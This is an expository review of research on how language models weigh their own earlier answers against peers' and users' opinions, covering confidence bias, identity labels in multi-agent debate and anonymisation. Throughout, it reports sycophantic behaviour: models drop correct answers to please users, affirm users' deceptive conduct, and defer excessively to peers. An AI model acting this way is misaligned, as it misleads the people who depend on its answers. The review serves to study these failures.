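
confidence in b = exp(score of b / τ) / [ exp(score of a / τ) + exp(score of b / τ) ]

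With τ = 1, the formula gives the probability that the software picks b. That probability is usually too extreme to use as a measure of confidence. On 40,000 separate questions, a τ of 3.3 brought Gemma's confidence closest to its accuracy, with an average gap of 9 percentage points.

This method has an advantage over experiments with people, because asking someone how sure they are leaves a memory of the exchange that may affect their next decision. Reading the scores adds nothing to the conversation, so the experimenters knew how confident Gemma was in its first answer even in trials where Gemma could not see that answer.

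Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores measure belief in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, using simple choices about images, such as which of two patches had more contrast. If the gap between two scores reflects the evidence a model has picked up, the model should be right more often when the gap is wider, even among equally difficult images. They found this pattern, and other signs that the gap reflects evidence, in three visual tasks and one memory task. In complex visual reasoning, the gap still predicted correct answers, but some of the other signs disappeared. Choosing between two latitudes is closer to the simple tasks, so the measure is probably sound there, but it would be less reliable in a debate about a long proof.

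### More confidence without more evidence

Making the first answer visible raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly what it should have been when the answer was hidden, and 0.21 too high when it was visible.

Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think more highly of an option because they chose it. They cite an experiment in which people judged which way a field of moving dots was heading and then estimated its exact direction. The estimates leaned toward the first judgement. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* had already adapted such human tests for 19 language models and found that models may judge or describe options in ways that favour their first choice.

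Gemma's earlier letter contained no further information about the city. Gemma still had the question in its prompt and its weights had not changed, so it could compute the same probabilities again, and the earlier letter was just one random draw from them. A person, unlike Gemma, can have a good reason to trust an earlier choice, because they may have forgotten the evidence behind it.

The case is less clear for o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. It changed 18.1% of its answers when it could see them and 42.6% when it could not. If the second prompt contained only the letter the model had chosen, that letter was the result of reasoning the model could no longer read, so it would be sensible to give it some weight.

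### How one model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in a model's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule requires. For example, a model that is 75% sure of its answer should drop to 56% when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as the rule requires. Supporting advice moved it close to the correct amount, at 1.095 times.

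Applying these averages to the 75% case gives a rough idea of what happens. Under Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall by 19 points, to 56%. When the first answer is hidden, the drop is 2.58 times as large, about 48 points, so confidence falls to 27% and the model switches to an answer it should have rejected. When the first answer is visible, the model gives opposing advice about twice the weight it should, which lowers confidence by 37.5 points, but seeing its own answer adds 21. The model keeps its answer with about 58% confidence, close to the correct 56%, because the two errors nearly cancel.

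The other models in the study combine these errors differently. The table shows how many percentage points their final confidence in the first answer was above or below the level Bayes' rule requires:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, answer hidden | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| No advice, answer shown | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| Opposing advice, answer hidden | −30 | −34 | −31 |
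| Opposing advice, answer shown | +9 | +1 | −25 |

For Gemma 3 27B, the two errors almost cancel when a peer disagrees and the model can see its own answer, which is the usual situation in a debate. An experimenter who tested only that condition might conclude that the model weighs advice well. Opposing advice influenced GPT-4o much more than seeing its own answer did. When an adviser disagreed, it switched in 87.9% of trials with its answer hidden and 83.8% with its answer visible. With no advice, however, it changed 35.2% of hidden answers and only 0.7% of visible ones, so an experiment that showed it its answer without any advice would make it look rigid, even though it usually switches when an adviser disagrees.

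GPT-4o's confidence was 15 points too low even when the adviser gave no answer, so up to half of its shortfall under opposing advice may come from the unusual prompt with "xx" in it rather than from the advice. The larger Gemma has the same problem to a lesser degree. Gemma 3 12B provides the clearest evidence that opposing advice itself has too much influence.

### The confidence at which switching stops

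Kumaran and colleagues also looked for the point at which Gemma stops changing its answer when an adviser disagrees. They asked it 10,000 questions in each condition, with its first answer hidden and a disagreeing adviser whose stated accuracy was 50%, 60% or 70%. Gemma followed advisers with higher stated accuracy nearly every time, so they could not find a threshold at those accuracies.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which Bayes' rule keeps the answer | Confidence above which Gemma kept it more often than not |
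|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The most telling case is the adviser with 50% accuracy. Gemma was told in the prompt that 50% was random chance on these two-option questions, so it should have ignored the advice. It usually switched anyway unless it was at least 77% confident. Random sampling can't explain this, because a confidence of 77% corresponds to a probability of about 98% before the rescaling. A second draw from the same probabilities would differ only about once in fifty times.

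The rate of switching fell steeply near each threshold, which Kumaran and colleagues describe as abrupt resistance. The steepness is not a fault in itself, because a listener who followed Bayes' rule and always gave the more likely answer would switch at a single exact point. Gemma's thresholds, however, were much too high.

Because of these thresholds, Gemma will look easily swayed on a set of hard questions and stubborn on a set of easy ones, even when it can't see its earlier answers. If it is told that a 60% accurate adviser disagrees, it will usually drop an answer it holds with 85% confidence but keep one it holds with 97% confidence.

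### What the extra confidence attaches to

Gemma might have kept its visible answers by copying them without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues gave it a task it could do perfectly, picking the even number out of two, and in some trials replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own visible answers, so it must have reread the question in most trials. It may still have copied in some, since it kept the planted error in about a quarter of trials even though the task was trivial. When the model knows little about a city, rereading the question gives it less reason to change the visible answer.

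A second possible cause, that models rely on text in the prompt more than on what they learned in training, is unlikely to be the main one. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the evidence was also text in the prompt. The model still changed its answer less often when its earlier answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

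One control changed only the supposed source of the first answer, attributing it to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Seeing the answer then no longer made the model more likely to keep it. The final answer differed from the first in 33.2% of trials when the first was visible and in 31.3% when it was hidden. A rational reader would give more weight to the other model's answer than to its own earlier one, because only the other model's answer is evidence about the city. However, the prompt may have encouraged the model to disregard the other model's answer by calling its accuracy unknown. Experiments that remove attribution labels from debates test the same idea with full arguments.

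Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) reached a similar result in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* by changing where the answer appeared in the conversation. Chat models receive text in turns marked as the user's or the assistant's, where the assistant is the model itself. The experimenters took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and put each of the four options, one at a time, into either the assistant's reply or the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

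Six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it came from the user. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points when the experimenters read the probability of "true", 18.1 points when the model gave a percentage, and 26.8 points when it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Since only one of four options can be right, the four confidences should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own.

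The model would not have chosen most of those options, so text that looks like its own reply is enough to raise its confidence, even if it never made that choice. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had grounds for it. That would be a reasonable inference about real replies, but here it was false. They also note that a tendency to please the user should have produced the opposite result. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of position, because in at least one of the prompts the wording changed too, from "your answer" to "the answer".

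Training offers a simpler explanation. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models overlook errors in their own output that they catch when the same errors come from elsewhere. It measured this blind spot at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models trained on few examples of writers correcting mistakes rarely produce words that introduce a correction. When the experimenters forced replies to continue with "But" or "However", the models made more corrections. On this account, a model stands by its answer because replies in its training data usually continue as they began, not because of anything like loyalty to an earlier choice. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could learn from the same data that assistants seldom contradict themselves.

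Earlier replies influence more than a model's choice of letter on a multiple-choice test. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a conversation in which a user asked for code using one method of plotting data and later asked for another. When the model could see its earlier reply, it carried over a setting from the first method, which caused a bug. Without that reply, it wrote correct code. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found that deleting earlier replies raised all six tested models' accuracy on questions about videos, by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points. Neither case involved a peer, so both effects come from inertia alone.

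### Why opposing advice counts for too much

Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the models too deferential. But they doubt that ordinary sycophancy fully explains the behavior, because they would expect a sycophantic model to overrate agreement as well as criticism, and Gemma overrated only criticism.

A different account comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They first measured how likely a model was to give each possible answer to a problem. In separate trials, they proposed one answer to it, as a remark by the user or as the output of a tool such as a calculator. The model never saw an answer of its own, so the situation resembles the trials with a hidden first answer. In simplified form, their law for two competing answers is

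new odds = (old odds)^w × effect of the message

Here w is the weight of the model's own first opinion, and Bayes' rule requires w = 1. In nine models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. A model that starts with a probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, therefore acts as if it had started between 61% and 81%.

Discounting the first opinion in this way could produce the lopsided reaction to advice without any special sensitivity to criticism. Suppose a model is 75% sure but treats this as only 63% (a w of just under 0.5), and treats an adviser's 70% accuracy as 82%. Its confidence drops to 27% if the adviser disagrees and rises to 89% if the adviser agrees. Gemma's average factors of 2.58 and 1.095 imply almost exactly these changes, yet the model in this example exaggerates the adviser's reliability equally whether the adviser agrees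 or disagrees. The lopsidedness Kumaran and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence against sycophancy.

This explanation is fitted to only two averages at one level of confidence. Gemma's confidence was accurate when its own answer was hidden and it received no advice, so the discount would have to begin when the model reads somebody else's answer. That is possible, because Kawada and Kellis found that w depends on the source. In all nine models, it was lower for tool outputs than for a user's remarks.

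Their results also limit what the even-number control can prove. In that control, the model mostly corrected an error that it could detect. But when Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles with a proposed solution, the models adopted 93–100% of the wrong solutions that they had rejected when asked only to check them. So a model that can detect a mistake may still not use that ability when it is given an answer.

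### How far the results reach

The adviser in the latitude experiment gave only a letter and a percentage, whereas a peer in a debate gives reasons that the model can check. The model usually sees its own reasons too, and these could make it more likely to keep its answer or could expose a mistake in it. The experiment measures how models weigh one unsupported opinion against another, so it can't show whether they recognise a good argument.

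Within that limit, the pattern also appears on questions that aren't about latitudes. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a formula to Gemma's answers on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, after adding four answer options to each question. The formula used Gemma's initial confidence, the advice, and whether the first answer was visible. The same formula then closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics problems. But not every model follows the pattern. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2% of trials) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), so it apparently could not use the advice.

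The models are also old. GPT-4o and o1-preview came out in 2024 and Gemma 3 in early 2025. Of the two effects, the extra confidence in a visible answer is better supported in later models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found it in GPT-5.2, and Qian's opinion debates suggest the same effect, since Qwen3.8-27B's probability for an option rose sharply once the model had stated it. The best newer evidence that models move too far toward other people's answers comes from Kawada and Kellis, whose models include Gemma 4.

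Results are mixed when models receive actual evidence. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models judging whether to convict a defendant came fairly close to Bayes' rule by default. Their main error was that weak evidence sharply lowered the probability of conviction when it followed strong evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models as they chose experiments and received results, and found that they did not cling to their initial assumptions.

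*DERELAB* (2026) tests conclusions that a new fact can overturn. It reports significant confirmation bias, a pull toward what the model already believes, in 17 of 19 combinations of a model and a type of reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues had found no sign of confirmation bias, but they defined it as giving extra weight to advice that agrees with the model's answer. Both results can be true, because a model can keep its conclusion without giving extra weight to advice that supports it. In *DERELAB*, the bias almost disappeared when Qwen3-32B reasoned at length before answering. If other models behave similarly, results from models that answer with a single letter will overstate how strongly models that reason first stick to their earlier answers.

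## Removing the labels that say who wrote each answer

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) left a model's earlier answer in the prompt and removed only the words that identified it as the model's own, whereas Kumaran and colleagues removed the answer itself. Choi, Zhu and Li, who had already written *Debate or Vote*, released this second study in October 2025 as *Measuring and Mitigating Identity Bias in Multi-Agent Debate via Anonymization* and published a revised version in 2026 as *When Identity Skews Debate*.

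### Two rates and the gap between them

In the main experiments, five copies of one model answered a question, and each copy then read its own reply and the reply of one peer. Choi and colleagues counted only the cases in which those two answers differed, and calculated two rates:

- The conformity rate is the share of these cases in which the copy's next answer matches the peer's last answer.
- The obstinacy rate is the share in which the copy's next answer matches its own last answer.

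The conformity and obstinacy rates need not add up to 100%, because a copy can move to a third answer. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B had a conformity rate of 35.9% and an obstinacy rate of 31.9%. In the remaining third or so of the disputes, it gave neither of the two answers it had read.

A high conformity rate doesn't prove that a copy defers too much to its peers, because the copy may have thought the peer's answer more likely all along and given its own by chance. To separate belief from the effect of the label, Choi and colleagues describe a copy's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The probability that the copy gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. (Formally, the copy draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution and then draws an answer using them, but each answer's average probability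 is still its share.) Reading an answer adds w_self to its count if the label marks it as the copy's own, and w_peer if the label marks it as a peer's.

Let a be the copy's count for its own answer before it reads anything, b its count for the peer's answer, and N the total of all counts after reading. Then

obstinacy = (a + w_self) / N

conformity = (b + w_peer) / N

Subtracting the first from the second gives

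gap = [ (b − a) + (w_peer − w_self) ] / N

The term b − a is the difference in prior belief. The term w_peer − w_self is the extra weight an answer gets because of its label, which Choi and colleagues call identity bias.

Suppose a copy's counts are 6 for its own answer, 4 for the peer's and 2 for a third option. The labels give its own answer a weight of 2 and the peer's a weight of 6. After reading, the counts are 8, 10 and 2, for a total of 20. The copy repeats its own answer 40% of the time and adopts the peer's 50% of the time, so the gap is +0.10, even though the copy started with a higher count for its own answer. If both answers had a weight of 4, the counts would be 10, 8 and 2, and the gap would be −0.10.

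The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them, or 0.20 in this example. It is positive when labels shift the copy toward the peer's answer and negative when they shift it toward its own. Here it equals (w_peer − w_self) / N exactly, because removing the labels changed how the weight was divided but not its total.

The formula adds the same amount for a careful proof as for a bare guess, and Choi and colleagues say a later version could include the quality of a reply. When they fitted the formula to debates among copies of Qwen2.5-7B, it gave a gap of 0.452 on medical questions (0.435 measured) and 0.483 on GPQA (0.392 measured). The formula can therefore describe the rates fairly well, though models may not keep anything like these counts.

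### What the anonymous prompt changes

The standard prompt, like the one in *Debate or Vote*, labels the copy's own reply "your most recent opinion" and introduces the peer's with "Based on the following other agents' opinions". The anonymous prompt lists both replies in random order under a single heading, "Based on the following opinions from agents". Both prompts end with the same request to consider the agents' opinions and give an updated answer.

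Choi and colleagues give several pairs of replies, including one about a 24-year-old woman with a slight fever, a dry cough and patchy shadows on both lungs. One copy had correctly chosen erythromycin because it works against *Mycoplasma*, a bacterium that often causes such mild pneumonia. Its peer had chosen amoxicillin and cited clinical guidelines. With labels, the copy switched to amoxicillin, and its new reasoning didn't mention *Mycoplasma*. Without labels, it noted that the two opinions differed, considered both and chose erythromycin.

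The two prompts differ in more than the labels. In the standard prompt, the copy's own reply always comes first, so the coefficient also includes any effect of position. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) varied authorship and position separately and found that authorship mattered much more. The wording is a bigger problem, because the standard prompt includes an instruction to base the answer on the *other* agents' opinions, and a model that follows it will favor its peer's answer.

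### Deference was more common than attachment

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions: GPQA, the professional medicine part of MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table gives the Identity Bias Coefficient for each model on each set.

| | GPQA | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
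| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |

Labels favoured the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations, contrary to the usual complaint that debating models stick to their first answers. The largest effect was in Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disputes and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, and the gap fell to 0.024.

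That fall is to be expected among copies of one model, because without labels the gap should be close to zero however the model chooses its answer. Suppose two copies answered A and B, and each reads the other's reply. Without labels, and with the answers in random order, both receive the same prompt. If that prompt leads to A 70% of the time, the copy that began with A is obstinate 70% of the time and the copy that began with B conforms 70% of the time, so the gap averages out to zero. The same would happen with a model that ignored the arguments and always took the first answer on the list. Choi and colleagues likewise expect differences in belief to cancel on average. A gap near zero therefore confirms that the labels are gone, but it isn't evidence that the model has begun to judge arguments by their content.

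The gap with labels is therefore, by itself, a fair measure of the labels' effect, and in several combinations it is smaller than the coefficient. For Llama on the medical questions, the gap was 0.151 with labels and −0.157 without. By symmetry, the gap without labels should be about zero, so the −0.157 must come from chance or from a leftover difference in how the prompt presented the two replies. The coefficient of 0.307 adds the sizes of the two gaps, so it probably overstates Llama's deference.

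Mistral 7B on school mathematics is the clear exception to the pattern. With labels, it kept its own answer in 53.5% of disputes and adopted the peer's in 23.3%. Removing the labels changed these figures to 45.9% and 30.2%, so the labels can account for only about half of the gap between the two rates.

This result is compatible with the latitude experiment, where Gemma kept its answer more often when it could see it. Here the model always sees both answers, and the experiment tests which one it gives more weight. Still, other experiments make it doubtful that models generally give less weight to their own text. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against their answer. All seven changed their answers more often when the prompt described the argument as their own work from an earlier session than when it named no author. The average difference was 7.1 percentage points, and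 for Qwen3.5-4B it was 18.7.

How the prompt describes the author of an answer seems to matter little when no answer is labelled "yours". *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave models drafts with wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone. GPT-4o-mini gave a wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the prompt attributed the draft to a teammate, 25.0% when it named an unverified tool and 28.1% when it named no source. Without a draft, the rate was 1.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 were misled less often, but the label made little difference to them either. With only 64 to 70 questions per condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

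These results suggest that much of the deference in Choi and colleagues' debates came from the standard prompt's contrast between "your" opinion and the opinions the model was asked to use. Researchers could test this with a debate prompt that gives both replies the same role but keeps the names.

### More right answers kept, but no gain in accuracy

Choi and colleagues measured two kinds of switch that a label can cause. "Subversion" is the rate at which a copy with a right answer switches to a wrong one after reading a peer's wrong answer. "Correction" is the rate at which a copy with a wrong answer switches to the right one after reading a peer's right answer. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, removing the labels cut subversion by 64.3% and correction by only 14.9%. Subversion also fell by a larger proportion than correction in most other combinations of model and benchmark.

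However, the groups' final answers hardly improved. Across all five models, accuracy without labels was higher in six of the 20 combinations, lower in ten and the same in four, and averaged 0.3 percentage points lower. The biggest change was a drop from 37.4% to 32.3% for Llama on GPQA, but that is a difference of ten questions out of 198. Choi and colleagues looked at five cases in which a Llama copy kept a right answer with labels and lost it without them. In four, the copy gave the replies equal weight and reached the wrong conclusion. In the fifth, it reasoned at great length and never stated an answer.

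Removing the labels can improve individual copies without improving the group, as happened with Qwen2.5-32B. With labels, a copy adopted its peer's answer in four out of five disputes, so the 64.3% cut in subversion from removing them must have saved many right answers. But the group answers by majority vote among five copies, and the majority was right on 92.3% of the medical questions with labels and 91.9% without, a difference of one question out of 272. On questions this easy for the model, disputes are few, and one copy that keeps its answer seldom decides the vote.

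In Choi and colleagues' theoretical model of debate, reading other copies' answers does not change the expected probability of the right answer, however much weight the labels lead a copy to give each answer.

### More peers, another round and different roles

The Identity Bias Coefficient of Qwen2.5-7B fell on all four benchmarks when the model faced four disagreeing peers instead of one. Four opposing answers outweigh one even without labels, and the coefficient subtracts that effect, so the drop doesn't show that the model resisted its peers. In the made-up example above, where the copy's own answer has a weight of 2 and each peer's has a weight of 6, going from one opposing peer to four would lower the coefficient from 0.20 to about 0.17, while the peers' total influence would grow.

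In the experiments, the coefficient rose from the first round of debate to the second. The second round starts from answers that the labels have already influenced, so part of the first round's deference carries over.

Choi and colleagues also tested what they call heterogeneous agents. These were still copies of one model, but each had instructions to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician, a programmer or a general assistant. The coefficient on the medical questions was lower than for copies without roles:

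| | No roles | Five roles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.408 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.584 | 0.390 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.200 | 0.122 |

*Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) provides the closest evidence for groups of different models. Groups of three models scored 30 political statements for factual argument, respect and emotional appeal, then revised their scores after reading one another's. Some groups consisted of copies of a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5.2), and one group combined all three. Dietrich adapted the coefficient to measure how far each score moved toward the peers' average, and compared groups that could see model names with groups that could not.

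When Dietrich hid the names only in the second round, the movement changed by at most 0.018 points. When he also hid the name of the model that had checked the facts beforehand, the movement was 0.030 to 0.087 lower than with visible names in the three groups of copies and 0.031 higher in the mixed group. None of these differences was statistically significant, though Dietrich takes the reversal in the mixed group as evidence that mixed groups are more robust. Two runs of the same condition, with all names visible, differed by 0.062 for Gemini and 0.037 for the mixed group, which is more than the supposed effect in either case.

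Dietrich hid the models' names, but each model could still identify its own scores. His weak results therefore don't rule out a strong effect of the labels "yours" and "theirs".

Labels can matter more when agents have to cooperate. In the games of *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents split into camps by labeled model family in all 24 experiments with visible labels, even when the labels were false, and in none of the 12 experiments without labels. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found almost no such effect when models reasoned step by step before answering. The exception was that having an ally from its own group lowered a model's conformity to another group's wrong answer from 6.7% to 3.9%.

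### When peers differ in skill

Copies of one model should ideally give their own answer and a peer's answer equal weight, because the two answers differ only by chance. When one agent is more accurate, its answer should get more weight. If there are two options and the agents make mistakes independently, Bayes' rule weights each agent's answer by the logarithm of that agent's odds of being right. A peer that is right 80% of the time should then count about 3.4 times as much as a model that is right 60% of the time.

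Choi and colleagues accept that identity can carry useful information, and they tested whether anonymity stops agents from learning from an expert. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B agents adopted the answer of the agent playing a doctor in 52.2% of disputes with labels and 34.8% without. They adopted the general assistant's answer in 64.3% with labels and 42.9% without. Both rates fell by a third, so removing the labels didn't reduce the doctor's influence more than the assistant's. But this test provides little evidence about expertise, because the doctor and the assistant were about equally accurate. The sample may also be very small, since 52.2% could be as few as 12 out of 23 disputes, and 64.3% as few as 9 out of 14.

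Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, studied real differences in skill. Teams of four different models discussed hard questions for four rounds and then voted. Some teams learned which member was the expert on each question, usually a member that had answered it correctly alone. This raised accuracy from 76% to 83% on GPQA and from 63% to 75% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Always following a member with the right answer, where there was one, would have given 88.8% and 79.0%. The label was therefore valuable, and the teams used only part of its value. (No real team could have this label, because the experimenters needed the answer key to assign it.)

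In a second kind of task, naming the expert didn't help. Teams of older, smaller models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon, and only one member of each team, the expert, had the reasoning behind NASA's ranking. The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's when nobody knew who the expert was, and 82% larger when everybody did. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because spacesuits already control temperature. Another member said these points were valid but proposed ranking the heater eighth as a compromise. Teams did worse the more often their members proposed such compromises. But compromising also limited the damage when Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the ranking.

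A label that marks skill is also only as reliable as the person who assigns it. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that authority labels moved models toward the endorsed answer whether it was right or wrong. Anonymity is therefore a sensible default when the models are equally skilled or nobody knows which is better, but it hides useful information when skill is reliably known.

### Recognising one's own text without a label

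Anonymity would fail if a model could tell which reply was its own. Copies of one model can hardly do this, because the same model wrote both replies and a copy has no memory of the previous round beyond what the prompt contains. In a group of different models, a model might recognize its own reply by its style.

Models do poorly when asked directly whether they wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models rarely claimed any text as their own, and when they had to pick the author from ten models, they did little better than chance. Earlier results conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found models had some ability to recognise their own text and preferred it, while another found that models picked the answer they thought best, whoever had written it. Training seems to play a part. *From Implicit to Explicit*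 (2025) cites a study in which the chat version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own writing on various tasks, while the version without chat training did poorly.

A model can also react to its own text without being able to identify it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next word as they read replies by several models. Each of five chat models was less uncertain when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. This could lead a model to give its own answer extra weight in a group of different models even after every label is removed, especially if the model is large. The experiments of Choi and colleagues could not have detected this, because every reply in a group came from the same model.

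## Objections from users and objections from other models

In most of Choi and colleagues' debates, models gave a peer's answer more weight than their own. This may be because training teaches models to agree with users, and they treat other models the same way. Alternatively, models may defer to any contrary claim in the prompt, whoever makes it.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message, and developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the chat model so that its replies score well with the preference model. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues traced sycophancy partly to this process. People and preference models both gave higher ratings to replies that affirmed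 the user's view, so training could reward agreement even when the user was wrong.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user mentioned manipulation or deception. Sycophantic replies also increased people's trust in a model, and the paper warns that users' approval of such replies can make models more sycophantic in later training.

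Giving up a correct answer, which Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) call factual sycophancy, is different from approving of someone's conduct. Their paper, *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found no consistent evidence that the two share a mechanism. Factual sycophancy is the closer parallel to a debate about a question with a correct answer.

Newer models vary widely in how easily a user can sway them. In one test, Shapira and colleagues gave each model a user's suggestion that contradicted the model's answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21% of the time. The suggestion was correct on half of the questions, so these rates don't show how often switching made an answer worse.

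*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models with user suggestions that were always wrong, presented in three ways. Average performance fell by 7% and 11% in two of them, and by 34% in the third, which added a misleading justification written by a model. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus did well without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to them, while Gemini 3 Flash resisted them best.

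### The same argument in two settings

Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers is better. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a model treats an argument differently when a user raises it as an objection. Eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and three Llama models, answered multiple-choice questions and explained their reasoning. For each model, Kim and Khashabi selected questions that another model had answered differently. The first model was right on about half of these questions, and the other model was right on the rest.

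They then showed the first model the other model's full reasoning. In one condition, the reasoning arrived as the user's next message. In the other, a new prompt set both answers side by side and asked the model to determine which was correct. The table gives averages over the eight models:

| Share of cases in which the model chose the other answer | User's next message | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
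| All questions | 56% | 44% |
| First answer right | 45% | 31% |
| First answer wrong | 66% | 56% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the other answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from another model, although the overall difference was within chance for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which adopted the user's answer 86.0% of the time and the other model's 56.5% of the time. GPT-4o mini adopted the user's answer less often than the other model's, at 37.6% compared with 46.1%.

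The user's message made models give up more right answers but also correct more wrong ones. If half of the first answers were right, accuracy on the disputed questions would rise from 50% to about 61% after the user's message and to about 62% in the side-by-side comparison. The setting therefore greatly affected how readily models changed their answers but had little effect on their final accuracy.

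The two prompts differ in more than the user's role, so these results don't show that the role caused the difference. The side-by-side prompt told the model to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering, while the user's message demanded only a letter. The side-by-side prompt also called the answers "First Response" and "Second Response", so neither label identified the model's own answer. Choi and colleagues found that removing labels that identify the model's own answer was enough to reduce deference in most of their debates.

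Wording had a larger effect than the setting. When the user gave only an answer letter, without reasons, models adopted that answer 24.1% of the time if the user formally asked them to assess it alongside their own earlier analysis. The rate was 53.8% after "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" and 84.5% after "The answer should be C". A model may treat the last message as a correction from someone who knows the answer, or as an instruction, and neither requires a tendency to please.

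Other language models wrote all the full arguments in this experiment, so it also shows how models respond to a peer's reasoning when a user delivers it. Ordinary debates are fairly similar, because in the 2023 format the software puts the peers' replies in the user's turn, and only a phrase such as "other agents" indicates that the user did not write them.

### Sycophancy between models

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, applied the idea of sycophancy to debates. They define it as excessive agreement with another agent that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. They ran five-round debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, copies of Llama 3.3 70B, and mixtures of the two, and used three main measures:

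- **Disagreement collapse rate:** among debates that begin with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right, the share that do not end with every agent giving the right answer.
- **Negative agreement rate:** among rounds that begin with such a disagreement, the share after which no agent gives the right answer.
- **Sycophancy score:** a rating from 0 to 100 by another model, GPT-5-mini, of how far an agent echoes others instead of reasoning independently.

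The highest collapse rate was 86.36%, for two Llama copies on CommonsenseQA. Despite its name, the measure includes debates that end in disagreement as well as those in which one copy gives in to the other. Suppose one copy begins with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The debate counts as a collapse if both repeat their answers for five rounds. It also counts if each copy adopts the other's answer in every round, because they keep swapping and never agree. A collapse rate of 100% could therefore mean that the copies never changed their answers or that they always adopted each other's. The conformity and obstinacy rates of Choi and colleagues would distinguish these two cases.

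The figure may also come from a small number of debates. A rate of 86.36% matches 19 out of 22 debates, or the same proportion of a larger number.

Adding a judge removes the ambiguity about debates that end divided, because the judge must choose an answer. With two debaters and a judge, the collapse rates were between 35.5% and 45.8%. A coin toss between a right and a wrong answer would give 50%, so the judges were only modestly better than chance on these disputes.

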